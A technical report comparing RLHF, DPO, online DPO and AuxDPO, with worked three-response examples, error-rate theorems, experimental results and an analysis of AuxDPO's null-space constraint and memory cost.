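When the reward model and the policy are limited in the same way, RLHF and ordinary DPO perform equally well, and online DPO can improve on them. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) had proved this tie under narrower conditions in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*. Their theorem for training with a reference policy assumes that the policy class contains the policies that fit the data best among all policies. Shi and colleagues drop this assumption by requiring the reward class to equal the set of DPO's implicit rewards, whose definition already includes the reference policy. Both methods then fit the same set of rewards to the same comparisons using the same likelihood, so they learn the same reward. RLHF's second stage returns the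 policy that defines this reward, because that policy is optimal for it.

Shi and colleagues changed the true rewards to 24, 12 and 0 to show that online DPO can beat both RLHF and ordinary DPO. Those two methods stop at θ ≈ 0.76 because comparisons of y₂ with y₃ keep θ from increasing further. Online DPO samples from the current policy, so as y₁ becomes more likely, these comparisons become rarer and the ones involving y₁ more common. It reaches θ = 2, and the value rises from about 15.6 to 20.3.

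Part of this gain comes from extra information. Online DPO receives new ratings throughout training, whereas RLHF in this comparison keeps a reward model fitted to the original pairs. It would be fairer to compare online DPO with a version of RLHF that also collects new comparisons and refits its reward model.

When both models are limited in different ways, Shi and colleagues give examples in which each method does better, though sometimes the advantage is slight or accidental. In one, the reward class contains a single function, which scores the responses 0.1, −0.1 and 0 when the true rewards are 1, 1 and 0, and so wrongly ranks y₂ below y₃. Optimising it still improves on the reference policy, and RLHF reaches a value of 0.73 while DPO stays at 0.67. In another, a larger reward class makes RLHF worse, because the best-fitting reward doubles the true reward gaps and the policy overshoots,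 but the loss of value is only about five millionths. The examples rule out a general ranking, but they are not evidence about which method usually does better.

### Why a policy is harder to learn than a reward

Developers usually build the policy and the reward model from the same network, which leaves open why the policy should be the limited model more often. Shi and colleagues favour the explanation that language models generate one token at a time. A reward model takes a finished response and outputs one number, whereas a DPO policy has to express the same information through its probabilities for each next token.

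Write y_t for the token at position t and y_<t for the tokens before it. For the optimal policy,

π*(y_t | x, y_<t) ∝ π_ref(y_t | x, y_<t) exp(q*(y_t | x, y_<t)/β).

At the last token, q* equals the reward r* of the finished response. At earlier tokens,

q*(y_t | x, y_<t) = β log E[exp(q*(s | x, y_≤t)/β)],

where s is the next token, drawn from the reference policy, and y_≤t includes y_t. So q* measures expected future reward, with extra weight on the best continuations.

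Suppose a response has two tokens and earns a reward of 1 if it ends well and 0 otherwise. After a certain first token, the reference policy ends well 10% of the time. With β = 0.1, q* for that first token is about 0.77. If a different reference ended well half the time, q* would be 0.93. With the original reference and β = 1, it would be 0.16. The policy's target differs across the three cases even though the reward function, and therefore the reward model's target, is the same.

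Swamy and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from the theory of reinforcement learning, where a Q-function gives the value of taking an action and acting well afterwards. A policy's logits, the scores it turns into next-token probabilities, are a Q-function. Computing a policy's implicit reward only takes logarithms, but finding the best policy for a reward means solving a reinforcement learning problem. A class of policies and a class of rewards can therefore match one to one even though one is much harder to learn from data.

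They liken this to the gap between checking a solution and finding one. They hypothesise that a modest number of comparisons is enough to learn a fairly simple reward, and that reinforcement learning then has to search only the policies that are optimal for simple rewards, while DPO has to search the whole policy class. This hypothesis concerns how much data each method needs, so it implies that DPO will catch up given enough data. An explanation based on a limited policy class does not imply this.

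### A two-token task and its error rates

Shi and colleagues turned the token-level argument into a theorem about a task where every response is two tokens long. Let d be the number of features that describe a token and n the number of comparisons. The reward for the first token depends on only k of the d features, with k much smaller than d. The reward for the second token includes a term that depends on all d features of the first.

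Both methods start with the correct weights for the second token, so they only have to learn those for the first. A reward model needs just k non-zero weights because it scores each token's contribution separately. A DPO policy's choice of first token must also account for the second token's reward. The weights for that future reward are added to the original k, so the policy's target can have d non-zero entries even though the reward is sparse.

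Error here is the average squared mistake in the reward gaps of the training pairs. Reward learning restricted to k non-zero weights has error at most of order k log d/n. DPO fitted by maximum likelihood has error at most of order d/n, and when n is large, no other way of fitting the DPO policy improves on that order in the worst case. With d = 1,000 and k = 10, these bounds are about 69/n and 1,000/n, ignoring constants.

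The restricted estimator is hard to compute in general because it must search over sets of k features. Shi and colleagues also analyse a practical alternative, which penalises the sum of the absolute weights and has an error of at most order √(k log d/n). However, the lower bound for DPO applies only when n is at least of order d² log d, and for such n, √(k log d/n) is larger than d/n. The theorem therefore establishes an advantage only for the restricted estimator, although the practical one may do better than its bound.

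The size of the advantage also depends on how sparse real rewards are. Shi and colleagues cite an estimate that an effective reward model can use between 4.2% and 7.5% of its features. For d = 4,096, this makes the ratio of d to k log d only between 1.6 and 2.9. The task is also designed to show the advantage, with the second token always repeating the first in the training data. The proof does not directly extend to responses of three or more tokens.

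Nika and colleagues had compared error rates without assuming sparsity. With n comparisons, d_R reward features, d_P policy features and adequate model classes, their bounds are of order √(d_R/n) for RLHF and d_P/(βn) for DPO, apart from a term for the penalty's effect on reward. At a fixed β, DPO's error falls faster as n grows, so DPO does better with plentiful data and RLHF does better when comparisons are few relative to the number of features. But a fixed β also keeps DPO short of the highest-reward policy. The best compromise is a β of order √(d_P/n), which gives DPO an error of the same order. The bounds then differ only in whether they depend on d_R or d_P. In the two-token task, DPO can need more data even when d_R and d_P are equal.

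### Experiments with restricted models

Shi and colleagues tested the four cases on GPT-2-large, a 2019 language model with 774 million parameters. They first fine-tuned it on 5,000 question-and-answer examples from PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset about the safety of responses. Another GPT-2-large model, trained to score harmlessness, supplied the true reward. They trained policies on 10,000 prompts with RLHF and online DPO, evaluated them on 2,000 more, and repeated everything with three random seeds.

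They limited the policy by freezing the first half of its transformer blocks, and the reward model by training only its last block and a new output layer. RLHF did better with the true reward and a half-frozen policy, while DPO did better with the limited reward model and a fully trainable policy. DPO also did better than RLHF when they limited both, which they attribute to an especially weak reward model. With both models unrestricted, they multiplied the rewards by 0.4, 1 and 4. RLHF's advantage over online DPO became clear as the scale increased, in line with the error term in the PILAF theorem.

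These results match the predicted directions, but the limited-reward comparison changed more than capacity. The reward model learned from the dataset's own safety labels, whereas DPO's preferences came directly from the model that defined the true reward. Some of RLHF's shortfall may therefore come from learning a different notion of safety. In the limited-policy comparison, half of GPT-2-large still has hundreds of millions of adjustable parameters, and the experiment does not show that they are too few to represent the optimal policy. Freezing layers may just have slowed learning over a fixed number of steps. The RLHF runs also replaced PPO with a more stable regression on reward gaps, so they are not direct evidence about PPO.

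In a separate experiment on the amount of data, Shi and colleagues trained DPO policies and explicit reward models on between 1,000 and 9,000 comparisons, using one set of labels for overall quality and another for safety. All the models reached at least 85% accuracy on their training pairs. The explicit reward models did better than DPO's implicit rewards as the number of comparisons fell.

Shi and colleagues cite published comparisons as evidence from larger models. They attribute one of DPO's early wins over PPO to a weak reward model, which started from GPT-2-large and was trained for only three epochs, and several of RLHF's wins to good reward models. These explanations came after the results. Since either method can win when both models are limited, the theory makes a testable prediction only if researchers can establish beforehand which model is limited.

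Swamy and colleagues controlled more of the differences between the methods. They trained Pythia models, a family of open language models, to summarise forum posts, and GPT-4o judged the summaries. DPO and the two-stage method used the same starting model, comparisons and optimiser. In the two-stage method, a reward model ranked 25 new summaries for each prompt, and DPO then trained the language model on the best and worst. They call this online DPO. This report counts it as a form of two-stage RLHF because the new labels come from a learned reward model rather than from raters.

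The two-stage method's lead stayed at 10 to 12 percentage points as the amount of preference data grew. Nearly tripling the set of prompts in its second stage added almost nothing, which is evidence that extra samples alone don't explain the lead. Much smaller reward models picked the best of several summaries almost as well as full-sized reward models, as one would expect if judging a summary is easier than writing one.

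Swamy and colleagues then made the two tasks more similar in difficulty. With two-word summaries, the lead shrank to about one point. It disappeared when the reward was ROUGE-L, which measures overlap with a human-written summary. To predict that score, a reward model must have learned the human summary, and a policy that had learned it could generate it directly.

Both results suggest that DPO has the harder learning problem, but they don't show whether its policy class was too small. A gap that stays the same over the available range of data could come from either a shortage of data or a limited policy class.

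### What RLHF optimises in a limited class

With an adequate reward model, RLHF's advantage over DPO depends on how performance is measured. RLHF's policy stage maximises V, so with exact optimisation DPO cannot achieve a higher V. V is a reasonable measure because DPO derives from the same objective, but a policy can have the highest value in its class and still be very different from π*.

In the limited-policy example with r = 1 and β = 0.1, π* splits its probability almost equally between two equally good answers, y₁ and y₂, while RLHF's policy puts nearly all of its probability on one of them. RLHF's policy gets more reward than the reference policy, which DPO returns, but it is further from π*. The total variation distance from π*, which is half the sum of the absolute differences in probabilities, is about 0.5 for RLHF's policy and 0.33 for the reference policy.

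Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, argues that this kind of collapse is a general risk when the reward is 1 for a valid output and 0 for an invalid one. Developers use such rewards to train models on problems with checkable answers. The objective is again expected reward minus a KL penalty, but a program that checks answers replaces the reward model. The reward is not learned, so any failure the analysis identifies comes from the policy and the objective.

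With a tabular policy, lowering β leads towards what Dymetman calls the filtered model, which is the reference policy with the invalid outputs removed and the probabilities of the rest rescaled. This keeps the reference's variety. A limited policy class may not contain the filtered model, and as β falls, a small gain in the share of valid outputs outweighs any loss of variety. For a language model, the easiest way to produce valid outputs almost every time is often to memorise a few of them.

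Dymetman computed an example exactly. The outputs are the 27 three-token sequences that can be formed from a vocabulary of three tokens, and the nine whose first and last tokens match are valid. The reference produces a valid sequence about 35% of the time. In the restricted policy, the third token can depend on the second but not the first, so the policy cannot represent the filtered model.

At β = 0.2, the trained policy puts 97% of its probability on the three sequences that repeat a single token, and at β = 0.1 it puts 97% on just one of them. The filtered model puts about 49% of its probability on the six valid sequences that don't repeat a single token. The trained policy's entropy, a measure of variety, falls from about 3.1 near the reference to 0.04 at the smallest β, while the filtered model's entropy is about 2.0. The trained policy's total variation distance from the filtered model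 ends near 0.67, although another policy in the same class gets within about 0.37.

Staying closer to the filtered model can lower accuracy. Dymetman also found the policy in the class that minimises the KL divergence from the filtered model to the policy, the direction that maximum likelihood uses. About 39% of this policy's outputs are valid, compared with 35% for the reference and nearly all for the collapsed policy. The collapsed policy is therefore better for a user who needs one correct answer. The lost variety matters more to someone who samples many attempts at a hard problem. Several studies that Dymetman cites found that training with binary rewards raised accuracy on the first attempt but lowered the chance of success over many attempts, sometimes below that of the original model. Dymetman presents collapse in a limited class as a qualitative prediction, not a theorem, because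 it depends on which policies the class contains.

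## How AuxDPO uses added variables to recover the RLHF policy

With an accurate reward model, RLHF does at least as well as DPO in a limited policy class, but it needs a second stage of training. Gopalan and colleagues designed AuxDPO to reach nearly the same policy as RLHF from comparisons alone. Close to the reference policy, RLHF's solution depends on only part of the reward function. DPO errs because it makes the policy fit the rest as well. AuxDPO adds learned variables to fit the rest of the reward function, so the policy only has to fit the part that determines RLHF's solution.

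### The RLHF objective near the reference policy

Let θ₀ be the parameters of the reference policy and ρ(x) the frequency of prompt x. The product w(x, y) = ρ(x)π_ref(y|x) is then how often prompt x comes up and the reference policy answers it with y. For a small change in the parameters, the expected reward in the RLHF objective changes roughly in proportion:

E[r*] ≈ E_ref[r*] + (θ − θ₀) · A r*.

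The matrix A has d rows and m columns, one column for each prompt–response pair. The column for (x, y) is w(x, y)∇log π_θ₀(y|x), the gradient of the response's log-probability, weighted by how often the response occurs. The product A r* is the sum of these columns, each multiplied by its reward, and it equals the gradient of the expected reward at the reference policy.

The KL divergence has no such linear term. It is zero at θ₀ and cannot be negative, so its slope there is zero and the leading term is quadratic:

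KL(π_θ ‖ π_ref) ≈ ½ (θ − θ₀)ᵀ F (θ − θ₀), where F = Σ w(x, y) ∇log π_θ₀(y|x) ∇log π_θ₀(y|x)ᵀ.

F is the Fisher information matrix. For a small change v in the parameters, vᵀFv is approximately the average squared change in log-probability, so F measures how much a parameter change alters the policy. This approximation is standard in reinforcement learning. Many algorithms use it to keep each new policy close to the last, as *Compatible Natural Gradient Policy Search* (2019) describes.

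Putting the two approximations together gives

E_ref[r*] + (θ − θ₀) · A r* − (β/2)(θ − θ₀)ᵀ F (θ − θ₀).

This is a downward-curving quadratic. Its slope is zero when βF(θ − θ₀) = A r*, which gives the local RLHF solution

θ* = θ₀ + (1/β) F† A r*.

F† is the pseudo-inverse of F, which equals the ordinary inverse when F is invertible. In a large network, F may not be invertible, because some parameter changes leave every probability the same. An update computed with F† does not move the parameters in those directions.

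Expanding the reward to first order and the divergence to second is consistent when β is large. Because θ* − θ₀ is of order 1/β, the linear reward term is of order 1/β, and so is the quadratic penalty once the divergence is multiplied by β. The next reward and penalty terms are of order 1/β², so for large β they are small compared with the terms the formula keeps.

### A natural gradient step

The formula for θ* has the form of a natural gradient step, which Kakade introduced to reinforcement learning in *A Natural Policy Gradient* (2001). Ordinary gradient ascent would move the parameters along A r*, and the result would depend on the parameters' units. If developers replaced θ with φ = θ/10, a step with the same step-size coefficient would move the policy 100 times as far. Multiplying by F† removes this dependence because F measures distance between policies rather than between parameter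 values. *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable* (2026) gives the same form for the natural gradient of the RLHF objective. In the local solution, the step length is 1/β.

The formula agrees with the tabular solution that DPO starts from. A tabular policy has one adjustable parameter per response, and its probabilities are proportional to the exponentials of these parameters. As *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* (2019) shows, the ordinary gradient for each parameter is proportional to the response's probability times the amount by which its reward exceeds the average, so the parameters of rare responses barely change. The natural gradient cancels the probability, and each parameter changes by r*(x, y)/β, up to a constant for each prompt. This gives the reweighted reference policy from DPO's derivation, which is the exact optimum for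 any β.

When the class is smaller, the step has a second interpretation. Write the linearised implicit reward as

r̄_θ(x, y) = β ∇log π_θ₀(y|x) · (θ − θ₀).

Kakade proved that the natural gradient is also the solution of a least-squares problem. Applied to RLHF, the theorem implies that θ* minimises

Σ w(x, y) [r*(x, y) − r̄_θ(x, y)]².

*Global Convergence of Natural Policy Gradient with Hessian-aided Momentum Variance Reduction* (2024) notes that the pseudo-inverse still gives a minimiser when F has no inverse. Near the reference policy, then, both RLHF and DPO find the point nearest to r* on the same flat set of expressible rewards. RLHF measures distance by squared error, weighting each response by its probability under the reference policy, while DPO uses a count-weighted KL divergence.

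Under some conditions, the two distances lead to the same solution. When the reward gaps are small, the KL divergence for a pair is close to one eighth of the squared error in its gap. If both responses in every pair are also independent samples from the reference policy, the sum of squared errors over pairs has the same minimiser as RLHF's sum, so DPO reaches the local RLHF solution without added variables. Many datasets contain pairs from other models, or pairs selected because the responses differed in quality, and there the pair counts can lead DPO to a different solution.

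### Rewards that lead to the same policy

The formula for θ* depends on the true reward r* only through A r*. Two rewards r₁ and r₂ therefore have the same local solution exactly when A(r₁ − r₂) = 0, meaning that their difference lies in the null space of A. Gopalan and colleagues call each set of rewards that share a solution an equivalence class.

Adding a null-space vector δ to the reward leaves the gradient of the expected reward unchanged, so RLHF moves the parameters in the same way to first order. The null space always includes vectors that add the same constant to every response to a prompt, because the probabilities of those responses sum to one and their gradients therefore cancel. In a tabular class, these are the only null-space vectors, so each group contains a single reward up to a constant for each prompt. In a parametric class, the null space has at least m − d dimensions.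 For a language model, this is nearly all m dimensions, since possible responses vastly outnumber parameters.

Each group contains one reward that the policy class can express, at least in the linear approximation. This is r̄_θ*, the linearised implicit reward of the group's own solution. Gopalan and colleagues proved that it has the smallest norm in the group, where the norm is the square root of Σ w(x, y) r(x, y)². With the weights w, every expressible reward is at right angles to every null-space vector, so adding a nonzero null-space vector to r̄_θ* increases its norm.

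In the three-response example, the policy has probabilities proportional to e^θ, e^−θ and 1, and the reference has θ = 0. The gradients of the log-probabilities at the reference are 1, −1 and 0, and each response has probability one third. Therefore

A = (1/3)(1, −1, 0) and F = (1/3)(1² + (−1)² + 0²) = 2/3.

A vector δ = (δ₁, δ₂, δ₃) lies in the null space when δ₁ = δ₂. The true reward (1, 2, 0) is therefore in the same group as every reward that puts y₂ exactly 1 above y₁, and the smallest of these is (−0.5, 0.5, 0). The reward of y₃ makes no difference because the probability of y₃ is highest at θ = 0, where a small change in θ hardly affects it. Even (1, 2, 4), which makes y₃ the best response instead of the worst, has the same local solution.

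### Adding δ to the implicit reward

AuxDPO uses DPO's loss but replaces the implicit reward r̂_θ with r̂_θ + δ, where δ has one entry for each prompt–response pair. Training adjusts θ and δ together to minimise

Σ n(x, y, y′) KL(P*(y beats y′ | x) ‖ P_{r̂_θ+δ}(y beats y′ | x)), subject to Aδ = 0.

This is the population loss, which assumes unlimited comparisons. A practical version uses a finite dataset and includes entries of δ only for the responses in that dataset. After training, developers discard δ and keep the policy π_θ.

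The sum r̂_θ + δ can match any reward function. In the linear approximation, the expressible rewards have dimension equal to the rank of A, and the null space supplies the remaining dimensions, for a total of m. Gopalan and colleagues argue from this count, but it is not quite enough on its own, since two lines in a plane have the right total but don't fill the plane if they coincide. Expressible rewards are at right angles to null-space vectors, which rules out such an overlap provided every response has positive probability under the reference. Each reward therefore splits in only one way into an expressible part and a null-space part.

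Because some choice of θ and δ matches r* exactly, the minimum of the loss is zero. If the comparisons are enough to determine r* up to a constant for each prompt, every minimiser satisfies

r̂_θ + δ = r* + constants.

Multiplying both sides by A removes δ and the constants, leaving A r̂_θ = A r*. In the linear approximation, A r̂_θ equals βF(θ − θ₀), so this is the equation for the local RLHF solution. The pair counts determine how DPO balances errors across pairs, so they don't affect AuxDPO's solution, which fits every pair without error.

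Without the constraint on δ, any θ could give zero loss, because δ could make up the rest of r*. For example, the policy could stay at the reference while δ equalled r*. Other constraints could also give every reward a unique decomposition, but they would generally divide it differently between the policy and δ. Restricting δ to the null space of A is the right choice because this space contains exactly the reward changes that do not affect the local RLHF solution.

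### The solution of the three-response example

For the true reward (1, 2, 0), A r* = (1 − 2)/3 = −1/3. Dividing by F = 2/3 and by β gives θ* = −1/(2β), which is −0.5 when β = 1.

The AuxDPO loss leads to the same value. The implicit reward is (u, −u, 0) up to a constant, with u = βθ, and the constraint requires δ = (a, a, b). To reproduce the true preference between y₁ and y₂, the fitted reward needs

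(u + a) − (−u + a) = 2u = −1.

The shared entry a cancels, so u = −0.5. The other two pairs then require a − b = 1.5, and some δ satisfies this. All three preferences fit exactly, and the policy is (0.19, 0.51, 0.30), with an average reward of about 1.20. This matches the published result for both sets of counts.

With equal counts, which independent sampling from a uniform reference would produce, DPO's solution of −0.43 was close to −0.5. The remaining difference arises because the reward gaps of 1 and 2 are too large for the squared-error approximation to be exact. With counts of 5, 5 and 50, most of DPO's error comes from the heavy weight on the comparison between y₁ and y₃, which does not affect AuxDPO.

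To determine θ, AuxDPO still needs data that compare y₁ with y₂ directly or compare each of them with y₃. If raters compare only y₁ with y₃, minimising the loss requires only that u + a − b = 1, and for every θ, some choice of a and b satisfies this. AuxDPO could then return a policy that raises the average reward or one that lowers it, with the same loss. More generally, it is enough for the comparisons to connect all the responses to each prompt, directly or through a chain of other responses. DPO can determine θ from fewer kinds of comparison. In the example, any one of the three pairs is enough, although the resulting θ may not be a good one.

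AuxDPO also preserved the order of the two best responses in the published example, but the theory does not guarantee this. If the reference policy instead has θ₀ = 2, as in the earlier case where DPO lowered the average reward despite equal counts, then A r* ≈ 0.070 and F ≈ 0.159, so at β = 1 AuxDPO raises θ by 0.44. The average reward increases from 0.90 to 0.93, but the probability of the best response, y₂, falls from 0.016 to 0.007. This fall is consistent with the RLHF objective, since maximising it exactly moves θ even further in the same direction, to about 2.66. Most of the easily available reward comes from shifting probability from y₃ to y₁, and the policy class cannot do that while also making y₂ more likely.

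### The guarantee for large β

Gopalan and colleagues proved that, for any tolerance ε, the AuxDPO loss has its minimum within an error of order ε of the RLHF solution if β is large enough. The theorem assumes Bradley–Terry preferences and concerns the exact minimum of the loss. β must be large for the local approximations to hold, and in their conference slides they depict a larger β as stretching the curved surface of expressible rewards until the part near the reference is flat. The required β depends on bounds on the first three derivatives of the log-probabilities, and they give no value for a language model.

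The guarantee as stated does little to distinguish AuxDPO from DPO. As β grows, RLHF, DPO and AuxDPO all return policies closer to the reference, so the differences between them eventually fall below any fixed tolerance. The more useful difference is that AuxDPO's error shrinks faster. RLHF moves the policy from the reference by an amount of order 1/β. AuxDPO's error is of order 1/β², which is small compared with that movement, while DPO's error is generally of order 1/β.

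The three-response example makes it possible to check this against the exact optimum, a comparison that the paper does not report. Setting the derivative of the true RLHF objective to zero gives

βθ = −1/2 + (3/2) sinh θ/(cosh θ + 2).

For small θ, the last fraction is close to θ/3, so when β is large the exact optimum is near −1/(2β − 1). AuxDPO gives −1/(2β), which differs from the optimum by about 1/(4β²). DPO with counts of 5, 5 and 50 gives about 0.40/β, which has the wrong sign however large β is. Solving the equation numerically gives the exact values below.

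| β | θ from AuxDPO | Exact RLHF θ | Average reward, AuxDPO | Average reward, exact RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | −0.050 | −0.053 | 1.017 | 1.018 |
| 2 | −0.25 | −0.33 | 1.09 | 1.13 |
| 1 | −0.50 | −1.00 | 1.20 | 1.42 |
| 0.5 | −1.00 | −3.74 | 1.42 | 1.95 |
| 0.1 | −5.0 | −20.0 | 1.99 | 2.00 |

At β = 10 the AuxDPO and exact RLHF solutions almost coincide, but neither improves much on the reference policy's average reward of 1. At β = 1, the value used in the published experiment, AuxDPO moves half as far as exact RLHF and obtains less than half of the available gain in reward. It does better on the penalised objective, which it raises from 1 to 1.12, where the maximum is 1.15. At β = 0.1 the rewards agree again because both policies put more than 99% of their probability on y₂, even though their values of θ are far apart. AuxDPO recovers the optimum of the linearised problem rather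 than the original one, and how much this difference matters depends on the shape of the reward as well as on β.

The error comes from the part of the reward that δ absorbs. In this example, AuxDPO splits (1, 2, 0) into (−0.5, 0.5, 0), which the policy fits, and (1.5, 1.5, 0), which goes into δ. If (−0.5, 0.5, 0) were the whole reward, θ = −0.5/β would be the exact optimum for every β. *Compatible Natural Gradient Policy Search* shows something similar for log-linear policies, where a natural gradient step is exactly optimal under a KL divergence limit if the values are replaced by their least-squares fit. The part in δ, (1.5, 1.5, 0), rewards the policy for making y₃ rarer. A small move from θ = 0 doesn't change the expected reward from this part, but a large one does, and AuxDPO ignores this effect.

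### When the local solution is a poor guide

With a different true reward, δ can account for all of it. Shi and colleagues' example of a limited policy has the same three responses and policy class but a true reward of (r, r, 0), for which A r* = 0. AuxDPO fits every preference by setting δ = (r, r, 0), so the policy stays at the reference. DPO does no better, but exact RLHF does if the penalty is weak. At the reference, moving θ in either direction gives no first-order gain in reward, so a method based on the first-order change misses the gain from a larger move.

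AuxDPO can also move the policy too far and lower the average reward. Suppose the true reward is (1, 2, 4). The local solution is still θ = −0.5/β, since it depends only on the difference between the rewards of y₁ and y₂. This policy has a lower average reward than the reference whenever β is below 1/(2 log 4), or about 0.36. At β = 0.1, AuxDPO puts over 99% of the probability on y₂, and the average reward falls from 2.33 to 2.01. DPO with equal counts also lowers it, to 2.05. Exact RLHF moves θ only to about −0.54 and raises the reward to 2.43, because its objective accounts for how much rarer a larger move would make y₃, now the best response.

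The raters here follow the Bradley–Terry model and the comparisons are unlimited, so the failure comes entirely from using the local approximation too far from the reference. Kakade was aware that natural gradients have this limit. A small enough step is certain to improve the policy unless the gradient is zero, but for longer steps Kakade suggested a line search, which tries different step lengths and keeps one that helps. Practical RLHF takes many small steps and re-estimates the gradient as the policy changes, whereas AuxDPO computes A once, at the reference, and β alone sets the step length. Rafailov and colleagues' default β of 0.1 may therefore be too small for the theorem to apply.

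In a 2025 talk, Gopalan said that AuxDPO could alleviate "some, if not all" of DPO's problems, which is a fair description of the theory. AuxDPO removes the dependence on pair counts when the comparisons determine the reward, and for large β it improves the policy in the same direction as RLHF. RLHF guarantees at every β that the average reward won't fall below that of the reference policy, but AuxDPO does not.

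The Bradley–Terry assumption also matters because r̂_θ + δ gives each response a single score, however many variables AuxDPO adds. *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) shows that, under some conditions on how extreme the preferences and scores are, no such score can remove the error left by preferences that violate the Bradley–Terry model. The minimum of the AuxDPO loss is then above zero, and the pair counts can again affect which policy AuxDPO selects.

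The result also depends on how precisely training enforces the constraint. In the three-response example, let the first two entries of δ be a₁ and a₂ instead of a single a. Fitting the preference between y₁ and y₂ then requires 2u + a₁ − a₂ = −1, so u rises by half of any increase in a₂ − a₁. If a₂ exceeds a₁ by 1, the loss is zero with the policy still at the reference. If a₂ exceeds a₁ by more than 1, the policy moves towards y₁ and the average reward falls, as it did under DPO.

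## AuxDPO on language models, its results and its memory cost

AuxDPO depends on keeping δ in the null space of A. That constraint is easy to check by hand with three responses and one parameter, but a language model has billions of parameters and far too many possible responses for each to have its own entry in δ. Gopalan and colleagues therefore approximate both δ and the constraint. Their experiments show consistent gains over DPO, but because of the approximations, it is unclear whether those gains come from the mechanism in the theory.

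### The loss for a finite dataset

With n training pairs, practical AuxDPO has 2n auxiliary variables, one for the chosen response and one for the rejected response in each pair. Write g_w,i and g_l,i for the gradients of the two responses' log-probabilities at the reference policy. The loss is

−(1/n) Σ log σ(r̂_θ(x_i, y_w,i) − r̂_θ(x_i, y_l,i) + δ_w,i − δ_l,i) + λ ‖(1/2n) Σ (δ_w,i g_w,i + δ_l,i g_l,i)‖².

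The second term replaces the constraint Aδ = 0 with a penalty, weighted by λ, for letting Aδ differ from zero. Aδ is an average over the reference policy's own responses, and the term estimates it from the training data. Training adjusts d + 2n numbers, which is barely more than d because n is much smaller than d.

The estimate is sound only if the training responses are samples from the reference policy. In these experiments many are not, since some datasets contain other models' responses or the answer options of an exam. In the three-response example, with pair counts of 5, 5 and 50, y₁ and y₃ each appear 55 times and y₂ appears 10 times. Weighting by these counts changes the constraint from δ₁ = δ₂ to 55δ₁ = 10δ₂. The vector δ = (0.22, 1.22, −0.78) satisfies the new constraint and reproduces all three preferences while the policy stays at the reference. For every other θ, some δ also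 satisfies the constraint and reproduces the preferences, so the loss no longer determines the policy.

When few parameters are trainable, Gopalan and colleagues enforce the constraint exactly. They collect the 2n gradients as the columns of a matrix, compute a basis Γ for its null space, and write δ = Γc, which satisfies the constraint for every c. Training then adjusts the coefficients c together with θ. This method requires the whole matrix, which takes about 4 gigabytes for 9,600 pairs and 50,000 trainable parameters at four bytes per number. For the same pairs and all 8 billion parameters of a larger model, the matrix would take about 600 terabytes.

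For large models they instead apply a penalty to each batch, the small group of pairs that training processes together. Written as a quantity to minimise, the batch loss is

−Σ log σ(m_i) + λ_null ‖A_B δ_B‖² − λ_amp ‖δ_B‖².

Here A_B and δ_B hold the batch's gradients and auxiliary variables, and m_i is the difference in implicit reward plus β(δ_w,i − δ_l,i). The last term rewards larger values of δ. Gopalan and colleagues include it, with a normalisation or a small floor on the size of δ_B, to avoid the trivial solution δ = 0. For the 8-billion-parameter model they set λ_null to 1 and λ_amp to 0.01, kept each entry of δ between −1 and 1, and gave δ its own learning rate of 0.005. They trained for one pass through the data with four pairs per device.

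Because δ is limited, the auxiliary variables can add at most 2β to a pair's reward gap. The published settings do not include β, but at the common default of 0.1, δ could move a predicted preference from 0.50 to only 0.55.

### Too few training pairs for a null space

In the theory, the null space is enormous because possible responses far outnumber parameters. However, the finite version of AuxDPO has variables only for the responses in the training set, and these are fewer than the parameters.

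| Training data | Pairs | Auxiliary variables | Parameters per variable, 8B model | Parameters per variable, 0.6B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench 2 (80%) | 1,500 | 3,000 | 2,700,000 | 200,000 |
| MMLU-Pro (80%) | 9,600 | 19,200 | 420,000 | 31,000 |
| UltraFeedback | 340,000 | 680,000 | 12,000 | 880 |

These figures are approximate and assume one pair per prompt for the first two datasets. The constraint consists of d equations in 2n unknowns. If the 2n gradients are linearly independent, the only solution is δ = 0, and AuxDPO becomes ordinary DPO. The formula in Gopalan and colleagues for the exact version implies the same result, because the basis Γ has 2n − r vectors, where r is the rank of the gradient matrix. When the gradients are independent, r equals 2n and Γ has no vectors. Gopalan and colleagues do not discuss this case. It and the rest of this analysis are inferences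 from their formulas and settings.

The difficulty comes from leaving out the responses that are not in the data. In the full theory, changes to δ on other responses can cancel a change on the training responses. If the gradients of those other responses span the parameter space, any values of δ on the training set extend to a vector in the null space. The full constraint therefore does not restrict the training entries by themselves, and δ could absorb all the preferences. Setting δ to zero outside the training set usually leaves it no freedom. Neither case gives the division between the policy and δ that the theory relies on.

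Repeated responses are an exception. UltraFeedback contains four responses to each of about 64,000 prompts, so 340,000 pairs use the average response more than twice. AuxDPO indexes its variables by training pair, so each appearance of a response has its own variable. Two appearances of the same response have the same gradient, so adding 1 to one variable and subtracting 1 from the other leaves the gradient-weighted sum unchanged. The null space then has several hundred thousand dimensions, but these vectors give the same response different scores in different comparisons, so they are not changes to a reward function, which δ is supposed to represent.

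The batch penalty also removes most of this freedom, because the same response rarely appears twice in one batch. Even a batch of 32 pairs has only 64 gradients in a space of up to 8 billion dimensions. So few gradients are unlikely to be almost linearly dependent unless some responses are nearly identical.

### What the auxiliary variables can do in practice

The term that rewards larger δ makes δ grow in directions where the penalty is weak, but it does not create a null space where there is none. With λ_null = 1 and λ_amp = 0.01, those directions are the ones in which a unit-length δ gives an A_B δ_B shorter than 0.1.

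If the two gradients for a pair have the same length g and the angle between them has cosine c, changing δ_w and δ_l by equal amounts incurs a penalty proportional to g²(1 + c), while changing them by opposite amounts incurs one proportional to g²(1 − c). When the gradients point in broadly similar directions (c > 0), opposite changes incur the smaller penalty. Opposite changes are also the ones that alter the predicted preference, and raising δ_w while lowering δ_l reduces the preference loss.

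The extent of this depends on the gradients. If g²(1 − c) is below 0.01, the growth term dominates, and δ can reach its limits. For a pair with g = 10, c = 0.9, β = 0.1 and a predicted preference of one half, the difference δ_w − δ_l settles at about 0.005, which has almost no effect. A floor on the size of δ_B could keep this difference larger, but δ would then violate the constraint. Gopalan and colleagues do not report the size of δ after training or how closely it satisfied the constraint.

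If δ remains large enough to matter, it gives each training pair its own adjustment. A positive δ_w − δ_l makes the pair look better fitted than it is, so the pair has less influence on the policy. Statisticians use similar adjustments for suspect observations to limit the influence of outliers. In AuxDPO, the adjustments could reduce overfitting to mislabelled or unusual comparisons and improve performance on new data, even if A had nothing to do with the RLHF solution.

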